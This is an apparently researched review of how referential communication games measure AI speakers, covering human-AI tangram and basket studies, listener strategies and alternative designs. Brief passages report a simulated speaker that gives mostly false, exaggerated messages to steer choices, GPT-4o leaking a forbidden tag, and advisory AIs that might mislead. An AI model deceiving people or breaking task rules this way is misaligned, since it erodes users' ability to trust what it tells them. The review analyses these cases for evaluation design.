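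Fixed roles separate the two directions of communication, as in the basket study, but they need more pairs and give the listener fewer ways to influence the wording. Researchers who swap roles can get much of the same information by reporting results for each direction separately.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) introduced the puzzle task, with GPT-4.1 playing either role. According to a later paper by the two teams behind the basket and tangram studies, people in that task were more likely to adopt the AI's wording than the AI was to adopt theirs.

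### Why AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

In both studies, human pairs became more accurate and briefer, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs by the end, and AI pairs kept their descriptions long unless prompted to be brief. But the AI pairs' accuracy fell from 92% to 77% in the study with baskets and rose from 56% to 99% in the one with tangrams.

| | Baskets | Tangrams |
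|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Times each item returns | 4 rounds | 5 blocks |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every trial |
| Replies | Unlimited | One description, then a choice |
| Feedback | Between rounds | After every trial |
| Speaker's job | Go through 12 items in order | Describe one highlighted item |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | Not shown again | Kept in the model's input |

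Several of these differences could explain the conflict. With tangrams, the screen marks the target, so the speaker cannot lose track of it. Both models also learn after every trial which description worked. Each tangram is the target once per block, so ruling out earlier targets could raise a guesser's average accuracy from 10% to 29%. Doing so would help a model with a complete transcript more than a person relying on memory, though it would help in the first block as well as the last.

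In June 2026, members of both teams published a joint follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of identical models, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5, played five rounds with the baskets. One prompt, like the original in the basket study, instructed the model to be concise but informative. The other, adapted from the humanlike prompt in the tangram study, required descriptions to be as short as possible, with only one or two words in later rounds. Each combination of model and prompt had ten games.

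With the general prompt, GPT-5.2 used 1,251 words per round on average and GPT-5.5 used 710, and both shortened their messages only modestly over the rounds. The forceful prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76% respectively. GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket in the first round to about three in the fifth, and its accuracy stayed at 97.5%. GPT-5.2 became brief too, but its accuracy in the last round was 92.5%. Some of its short labels, such as "dark round basket", fitted more than one basket.

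Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because of their prompts, rather than the model version or the objects. This explains the differences in message length well but not those in accuracy, because the AI pairs in the first tangram experiment reached 99% accuracy with a prompt that did not demand brevity. In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 also kept high accuracy with the general prompt, although its accuracy had fallen in the original basket study with a prompt of the same style.

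The follow-up handled the model's memory differently. In the original study, the model saw the current baskets once at the start of each round and never saw earlier arrangements again. The researchers chose this because human players couldn't see earlier arrangements either, but people could remember what the baskets looked like, while the model had only the words from earlier rounds. The follow-up kept each earlier round in the model's input as a picture, with correct placements marked in green and wrong ones in red. It also showed the listener's current placements as a picture instead of as text.

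The missing pictures are therefore a likely cause of the original decline. A model with only a transcript cannot check which basket an old description referred to, and it may copy an old order along with the old words. But the follow-up made several changes at once, including software corrections, so this remains an inference.

Reasoning could also matter. The original team ran a few extra AI games with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched on, and fourth-round accuracy was 91.7% at the low and medium settings and 100% at high, compared with 76.6% without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues saw no evidence of common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right in the first round can barely improve, and the decline had largely disappeared. The team ran each setting at most twice, so one bad game could change the results. Pairs of different models,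 such as GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse, and one pairing got only 8.3% right in the last round.

An experiment could settle the question by keeping the baskets and the prompt the same while varying whether the model sees pictures from earlier rounds and whether it reasons before replying. Ten or more games in each of the four combinations would probably be enough to detect a 15-point drop. The researchers should count wrong-order errors separately, because better memory might remove those without making the descriptions clearer.

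Researchers would then need to repeat any AI-only test with human listeners, because the humanlike prompt in the tangram study produced excellent results between two AIs but mediocre ones with people. The live studies with people used GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, both from 2025. GPT-5.5 has played the basket game only with a copy of itself, so its result doesn't show whether a newer model would keep a human listener's accuracy from falling. Vaduguru and colleagues found that training a small model with rewards for both success and brevity helped, but their listeners could not reply.

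### Shared wording without a shared history

Two AI players may use the same words for a figure because they agreed on them during the game or because they both started with them. To separate these possibilities, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, June 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 players, using its high reasoning setting, with 42 human pairs from an older collection of spoken tangram games. The board held 20 pieces, and players swapped roles after each correct guess.

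Their control is what they call a pseudo-dyad, an artificial pair built from two real ones:

1. Take a round in which one real pair describes a particular figure.
2. Find another pair's round about the same figure, at a similar point in its game and, where possible, with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Combine one player's words from the first round with the other player's words from the second.
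4. Measure how much wording the two share.

In an artificial pair, both players have described the figure before, but not to each other. If a real pair shares more words than an artificial one, the difference comes from their history together.

For people, the odds that a turn contained wording the two players shared were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. Two copies that had not played together used nearly the same descriptions as two that had.

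The measure may be too coarse to detect partner-specific wording in the AI games. It counted any turn that contained at least one shared expression, and the AI's turns averaged about 59 tokens, against about seven for people. Some overlap is almost certain in turns that long, and a score of 98% leaves little room for real pairs to score higher. Real AI pairs did reuse modestly more wording over time than the artificial ones, so their shared history may have had some effect.

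The AI pairs also had fewer chances to develop labels. Their games ended as soon as a speaker gave away the target's identifying tag, so they referred to each piece 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. But people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while the AI players had barely done so. The AI pairs succeeded 95% of the time overall, but their odds of failure tripled with each standard deviation increase in round number, which also suggests that long games were hard for them.

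Wang and colleagues did not test any pairs of a person and an AI, but their method suggests a simple extra test for studies with human listeners. Researchers can give the speaker's descriptions from the last round to people who have not played. If the original listeners score 90% and the newcomers 60%, the pair has developed a shared way of describing the pictures. If both score 90%, the descriptions were clear to anyone, and any improvement over the rounds probably came from the listener getting used to the pictures or from better descriptions in general. The AI is still a good speaker in that case, but its score is not evidence that it adapted to its partner.

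### Telling players that their partner is an AI

In both live studies, the researchers didn't tell players whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the basket study, they said it would be one or the other. In the tangram study, they used only the word "partner", and they made people with an AI partner wait for a random time so that the software would seem to be looking for another player.

Most players could tell whether their partner was a human or an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), players in the basket study rated human partners 77 on average and AI partners 13. In the first tangram experiment, 83% of those who had played with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who had played with a person. But when the AI was given the humanlike prompt, 59% of its partners thought they had played with a human, compared with 84% of players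 who had.

Hiding whether a partner is a human or an AI can make a comparison fairer, because any difference then comes from how the partner behaves and not from a label on the screen. It also makes the result less typical of everyday use, since people generally know when they are talking to a chatbot, and knowing this can affect how hard they try. Poelitz and colleagues' benchmark paper cites a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. Since repair is much of what a conversation adds to a one-shot game, disclosure could lower accuracy. It could also raise accuracy if people write more explicitly for a machine than for a person.

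Asking players after the game whether their partner was an AI can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of how the partner played, because a frustrating game may lead a player to decide that the partner was an AI. Researchers could instead tell a random half of the players at the start that their partner is an AI and tell the other half nothing, with the same model in both groups. A difference in accuracy or in the number of questions would then show the effect of knowing. A stronger design would also tell some people with human partners that they are playing with an AI. This isolates the effect of the belief but deceives those players, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

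## What does a high or low score show about communication?

Listener accuracy can change because of what players believe about their partner, even if the descriptions stay the same. Many other things can change it, and some make a score hard to interpret. Researchers still use the measure because it has advantages that other tests of an AI's language lack.

Researchers choose the right answer for each trial before the speaker writes anything. Nobody has to judge whether a description is clear or well written, so a rater's taste for long, polished sentences can't affect the score. The game also measures the description's effect on a person, who has to use it to find the target. If every candidate is the target equally often and nothing else reveals the target, listeners can beat chance only by getting information from the description.

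The same game can also compare very different speakers. A rule-based program from the 1990s, GPT-5.2 and a student can all describe the same photographs to the same listeners, who needn't know who wrote each description. Researchers can compare the speakers' scores without looking inside the systems or agreeing on what a good description contains.

### Listeners who find the target in another way

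A correct click doesn't show how the listener arrived at it. Psychologists have often taken high accuracy on ambiguous messages as evidence that listeners reason about the speaker's choice of words. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, checked this by asking listeners to explain their choices. They ran four online experiments with 60 recruits each.

The first experiment repeated Franke and Degen's game with monsters and robots. Every object was a creature wearing an accessory, and the speaker had no message for the robot or the scarf. Suppose the message is a red hat, and a robot and a green monster are both wearing one. The robot is the better guess, as in the simple trials with coloured shapes, because the speaker could have sent a message for the monster instead.

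After 66 trials, each listener saw two of the ambiguous trials again and typed a reason for each choice. On trials like the one with the red hat, listeners explained 27.5% of their correct answers by something other than this inference or a guess. Most of these listeners had picked the object that looked most like the message. The robot's hat happened to face the same way as the hat in the message, while the monster's faced the other way. Many of these listeners had nearly perfect scores over the whole game, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them from listeners who had made the inference.

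Mayn and Demberg then changed the materials. In one version, they replaced the speaker's messages for the purple monster and the blue hat with messages for the robot and the scarf. The logic of the trials was the same, but picking the object that stood out now often led to a wrong answer. The advantage of simple trials over complex ones fell from 2.16 to 0.46 in log-odds and was no longer significant. In another version, the speaker had a message for every feature, so nobody could work out the answer to a simple trial. Listeners who used some other strategy, mostly resemblance, still chose the supposed target 89.2% of the time.

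With plain shapes and colours, only one listener relied on resemblance, and people's explanations matched their accuracy much more closely. Mayn and Demberg used such shapes again in their 2026 study, where the largest group of listeners solved even the complex trials. Flawed materials had inflated some people's scores, but some listeners could reason about a speaker without them.

Listeners may not reason about the speaker unless they have had some practice. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined Frank and Goodman's study, in which the formula's predictions had correlated with listeners' bets at 0.99. They pointed out that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17% of the original items. In the rest, either the word fitted only one object or reasoning could not have determined which object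 the speaker meant.

They ran three experiments in which 5,625 people, after exclusions, each answered one trial. They also compared Frank and Goodman's listener model with a simpler one, in which the listener considers every object that the word fits and favours those that stand out. In the first experiment, with 24 conditions, the simpler model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.89 and Frank and Goodman's at 0.87. Without the predictions of 0 and 100%, the correlations fell to 0.61 for the simpler model and 0.52 for Frank and Goodman's. The simpler model was significantly better in both comparisons.

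The most telling trials showed a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A listener who reasons about the speaker should choose the blue boot after both "blue" and "boot", since the mitt and the green boot each have a word of their own. This is how often listeners chose it, where guessing between the two objects that fit would give 50%:

| Experiment | After "blue" | After "boot" |
|---|---|---|
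| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3, with a more exciting story | 61% | 37% |

In the third experiment, listeners read that a villain had planted a bomb in their city and that they had to help disarm it. They rated this version more engaging (88 out of 100, compared with 81), but their choices did not become more sophisticated. By contrast, people in the speaker's role in the first experiment usually chose the more informative word when there was one, 97% of the time if it was a shape word and 89% if it was a colour word.

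These studies mainly count against using accuracy to measure how listeners reason. If a person finds a mug because "spotted" fits only one of the candidates, the AI has communicated successfully, whether or not the person considered what else it could have said. An ambiguous description that depends on the listener to infer the rest is risky, though. Duff and colleagues conclude that people do not use the harder kind of inference by default when they see only one trial.

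For an evaluation of an AI speaker, the more serious problem is that listeners can succeed without using the description. Sikos and colleagues also had people guess which object a speaker meant when he said something incomprehensible. When two of the three objects were identical and the third had a different shape or colour, between 69% and 80% of people chose the odd one out. If researchers always made the odd one out the target, a speaker that wrote gibberish could score 80%, even though the nominal chance level is 33.3%.

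An AI speaker can also give the answer away. In the tangram game that Wang and colleagues adapted for models, each piece had a two-letter tag so that the listener could name its choice, and the speaker was not allowed to mention the target's tag. GPT-4o often mentioned it anyway in difficult rounds, so the researchers rejected it as a player.

### What a control without descriptions adds

Researchers can find out how much the description contributes to accuracy by showing some listeners the same candidates without it. They can also show listeners a mismatched description that the same speaker wrote for a different set of candidates. A mismatched description keeps the length and style of the real ones, but it may steer listeners towards a distractor that happens to fit, so the two controls can give different results.

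Suppose a speaker scores 70% with four candidates, or 60% after correcting for the nominal chance level of 25%. The researchers then show the sets to new listeners without descriptions, and these listeners pick the target 40% of the time. Correcting for this 40% baseline instead gives a score of 50%.

For a second speaker who scores 55% on the same sets, the same change lowers the adjusted score from 40% to 25%. The speakers keep the same order and the same 15-point gap in unadjusted accuracy, but the better speaker now seems to add twice as much as the other, up from one and a half times as much.

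The control also needs a large sample. With 200 independent guesses, a result of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so the first speaker's corrected score could be anywhere from about 44% to 55%, even if the 70% were exact.

A control score of 40% also points to a flaw in the design. If each of the four pictures is the target equally often, listeners without a description will average 25% even if one picture stands out, because that picture is the target in only a quarter of the trials. A score of 40% therefore suggests that the researchers tended to choose prominent targets, or that the order or layout of the pictures revealed the answer. Making each picture the target equally often fixes the first problem. If the control score still stays above 25%, the researchers should look for other clues that reveal the target.

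Researchers can also build test sets on which an easy strategy fails, as Mayn and Demberg did when they changed which messages the speaker could send. For example, if the target is often the largest object in a photograph, researchers can add photographs in which a distractor is the largest. If a speaker's score falls sharply on these, the speaker was benefiting from listeners' habit of clicking on large objects.

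### Partners that succeed without sharing concepts

Two players can also agree on which picture a symbol refers to without agreeing on what it means. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found an extreme case. They rebuilt the 2016 game by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, in which one small network sends another a single symbol for one of two pictures, and ran it 100 times with different random starting values. In one version, both networks saw the same two pictures. In the other, the listener saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so if the speaker saw a beaver, the listener saw a different beaver. The second version should have encouraged the networks to develop symbols for ideas such as "beaver".

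The researchers then replaced the pictures with lists of random numbers, which contain no objects. If the symbols stood for kinds of object, the networks should have scored 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

| Training game | Test: same pictures | Test: different pictures | Test: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

To see what the networks had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each network represented every pair of pictures, then correlated these similarities between networks. In the same-picture game, the correlation between successful partners was 0.98, but each partner's correlation with the image features it received as input was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados that were similar in the input (0.82) were dissimilar in the speaker's representations (−0.27), while a cabin in a field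 and a telephone went from almost unrelated (0.02) to very similar (0.94).

The networks seem to have compared low-level properties of the two inputs. When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. A symbol therefore meant something like "the one with more of this property", and the property might not be one a person would notice.

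The objection is much weaker when the listener is a person who has never met the speaker, because a private code is useless to that person, as Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2020. The networks in the 2018 study were also tiny by today's standards and learned no human language. Their success on noise is good evidence against treating accuracy between two machines as a sign of shared meaning, but we can infer little from it about a modern model that describes pictures to people in English.

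Listeners can score highly even when they and the AI use the same word differently. Suppose an AI calls a malamute "the husky" and the other three pictures show cats. Every listener will find the target, but if researchers replace one of the cats with a real husky, most will probably choose the husky. Researchers can check for this by keeping the description and changing the distractors. They can also give the listener a different photograph of the same thing, as in the 2018 game, so that the description has to fit the thing and not only one picture of it.

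Feedback during a game can hide the mistake, because listeners learn that "the husky" means this dog.

### False descriptions that work

A description scores well if it leads listeners to the target, whether or not it is true. Suppose the candidates include two grey cats and the target is the darker one. "The black cat" is false, but it will probably lead more listeners to the target than "the grey cat", which is true of both.

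Incomplete descriptions can succeed in the same way. "The one on the left" may be enough to find an object without telling a reader what the object is. A listener can also answer correctly after a badly wrong description. In the basket game run by Zeng and colleagues, an AI listener sometimes placed the right basket even though the AI speaker had described it incorrectly.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) uses simulations to compare speakers with different aims. The listener chooses among three options, whose value depends on features such as colour and shape. The speaker sends a message giving the value of one feature, such as "green, 100". One speaker tries to give the listener accurate beliefs, and another only tries to get the listener to choose well.

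| Speaker's aim | Messages that are true | Listener picks the best option | Listener's average reward, these options | Listener's average reward, all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Good choices | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

The speaker that aimed for good choices exaggerated the features that mattered for the immediate decision. This more than doubled the listener's reward on the options in that decision, but the listener then did slightly worse across all the options. A score based only on the immediate decision would have ranked this speaker far ahead.

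The same simulations suggest that false messages are less of a concern in simple referential games. When there was one valuable target and two worthless distractors, the speakers behaved identically and chose between two true messages. They had nothing to gain from a false message because a short true one was available. Photographs of look-alikes are a harder test, because the true description may be long or hard to find, and an exaggeration such as "the black cat" may work better than any short true phrase.

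The result also means that we can't tell from a simple referential game what the speaker is aiming for, because an honest speaker and one that would say anything to get the right click can have the same score.

To measure truthfulness, researchers can split each description into claims and have raters check each claim against the target, without seeing the distractors. For "the black cat on a wool blanket", a rater might mark "cat" as true, "black" as false and "wool" as impossible to tell. The raters should be people who did not play the game, since listeners who found the target may be more forgiving.

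Researchers should then report how many descriptions were both true and successful, because this can't be calculated from the two separate scores. If listeners find the target from 80% of the descriptions, and 85% of the descriptions contain no false claims, the share that are both true and successful could be anywhere from 65% to 80%.

How much a false detail matters depends on what the description is for. Someone looking for a photograph in an album may not care if the description wrongly calls a cat black. But a blind person who relies on the description can't check it against the picture, and will believe the cat is black.

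### Low scores with other causes

An AI can also fail because it doesn't see the pictures well enough, which has little to do with its ability to describe things. Before their main study, Wang and colleagues tested whether candidate models could read the tags on the tangram pieces. Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model from Meta, got 18.75% right, and GPT-4o got 90.0%. The researchers excluded Llama because they could not have interpreted its score, which would mostly have measured how well it could see the pictures.

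An AI can also lose track of the task, as GPT-5.2 did when it described baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had first tried GPT-4o and found that it could not handle four rounds with 12 baskets. Neither result shows that the model would describe a single basket badly.

Researchers can check whether an AI described the wrong item or described the right one unclearly by asking it, in a separate exchange, which candidate it was describing. Suppose an AI describes the right item in 80% of trials, and listeners find the item in 90% of those. Listener accuracy will be about 72%, plus a few correct guesses by chance. Another AI always describes the right item, but listeners find it only 72% of the time. Both get about the same score, but the first AI needs better memory or a simpler task, while the second needs to write clearer descriptions.

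To test whether the AI can tell the images apart, researchers can ask it about the difference that matters. For two red mugs, they might ask "Which of these mugs has spots?" and show the mugs in a random order. An AI that can't answer has a problem with vision. If it answers correctly but still writes "the red mug", it can see the difference but doesn't mention it. With two options, an AI that guesses will be right half the time, so each candidate set needs several questions.

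The interface can also cause failures. In Wright and Suhr's study, for instance, the speech synthesiser had trouble with the extra spaces that one speaker put in its text. Researchers can check for such problems by sending human-written descriptions through the same interface. If listeners also struggle with those, the interface is probably at fault. Even if listeners understand them easily, the interface may suit people's writing better than the AI's, so the researchers should also try the AI's descriptions in another format.

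These controls matter most to someone who wants to know what a model can do or how to improve it. A company deciding whether to release a system may care only about the overall result, since a customer still gets the wrong spare part even if the AI's only mistake was losing its place in the catalogue.

### Instructions, explanations and advice

Most people who use an AI want things like instructions for repairing a tap, an explanation of a test result or advice about a job, not a description that picks out one of four pictures. Some of the same skills apply, because a good description and a good instruction both depend on noticing what the reader could confuse and using words the reader knows.

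Referential games differ greatly from real instructions. In a game, the speaker usually sees everything that the listener could choose by mistake, but an AI that writes "turn the small valve" doesn't know how many valves are under the sink. Instructions also have several steps. If a reader gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from an error, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

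An explanation has to work in new situations, so a better way to measure it is to test whether people can answer new questions after reading it. The simulated speaker that exaggerated would do badly on this test, because its listeners chose well among the options in front of them but learned less about the others.

The players in a referential game win or lose together, so the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener. An AI that gives advice may have a reason, for example if it recommends products for the company that runs it. A high score shows that the AI can make itself understood, which would help it mislead people as much as inform them.

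The best evidence on whether success in referential games carries over to other tasks would come from testing the same systems on both. Zeng and colleagues describe one experiment that comes close, by Yilun Hua, Evan Wang and Yoav Artzi (2025), who trained language models to develop short, accurate expressions during a conversation, using only text. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% in a referential task and did better than the untrained versions at answering questions about documents over several turns.

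This shows that training for reference can help with something else. But the experiment compared models before and after one kind of training, so it doesn't show that a model's referential score predicts how well it will explain or advise. To test that, researchers would need to score many different systems in a referential game and, separately, on how well people follow their instructions. Ten systems would be too few, because a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 systems, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79.

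### A game without distractors

Hakimov, D’Agostini and colleagues, in *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), tried an alternative that needs no candidate set. One model, the describer, writes a description of a target picture. An image generator that never sees the target draws a picture from the description. The describer compares the drawing with the target and sends corrections for up to ten turns, stopping early if it accepts the drawing. The 140 targets included photographs, charts, simple shapes and geometric diagrams.

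A game in which an image generator draws the target from the description is closer to giving instructions, and it catches some failures that go unnoticed when the listener chooses from several pictures. "The black cat" might be enough to pick out a dark grey cat from four pictures, but the generator would draw a black one. If the description mentioned only the cat's position, the generator would have to make up the rest.

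When a task has no right answer, however, somebody has to judge the result. Three of the researchers rated how similar each drawing was to the target on a scale from 0 to 10, for one pair of models. Their ratings correlated at only 0.48 on average. On whether the first or the last drawing was closer to the target, their agreement was 0.29 (Cohen's kappa). The best machine judge, GPT-5.2, correlated with the human ratings at 0.56, and all three machine judges gave higher scores than people did.

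The score also depends heavily on the image generator. Averaged over the three machine judges, using GPT-5.2 instead of Qwen3-VL-30B as the describer raised the score by about 0.6 points, and switching to the better image generator raised it about as much. Hakimov and colleagues nevertheless call the describer the dominant factor in quality.

Improvement from turn to turn can also be misleading, because a describer can seem to communicate better over time simply by starting badly. When GPT-5.2 could use only ten tokens per message, the final drawing scored higher than the first in 64% of games. With 200 tokens, it did so in only 18%, mainly because the first drawing was already good. The longer messages still produced better final drawings.

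No people took part as players, so the game measures how well one model can direct another. Researchers could test communication with people by having a person draw, although the result would then depend on that person's drawing skill. They could also restore a correct answer by showing someone new the finished drawing, the target and several similar pictures, and asking which picture the drawing copies.
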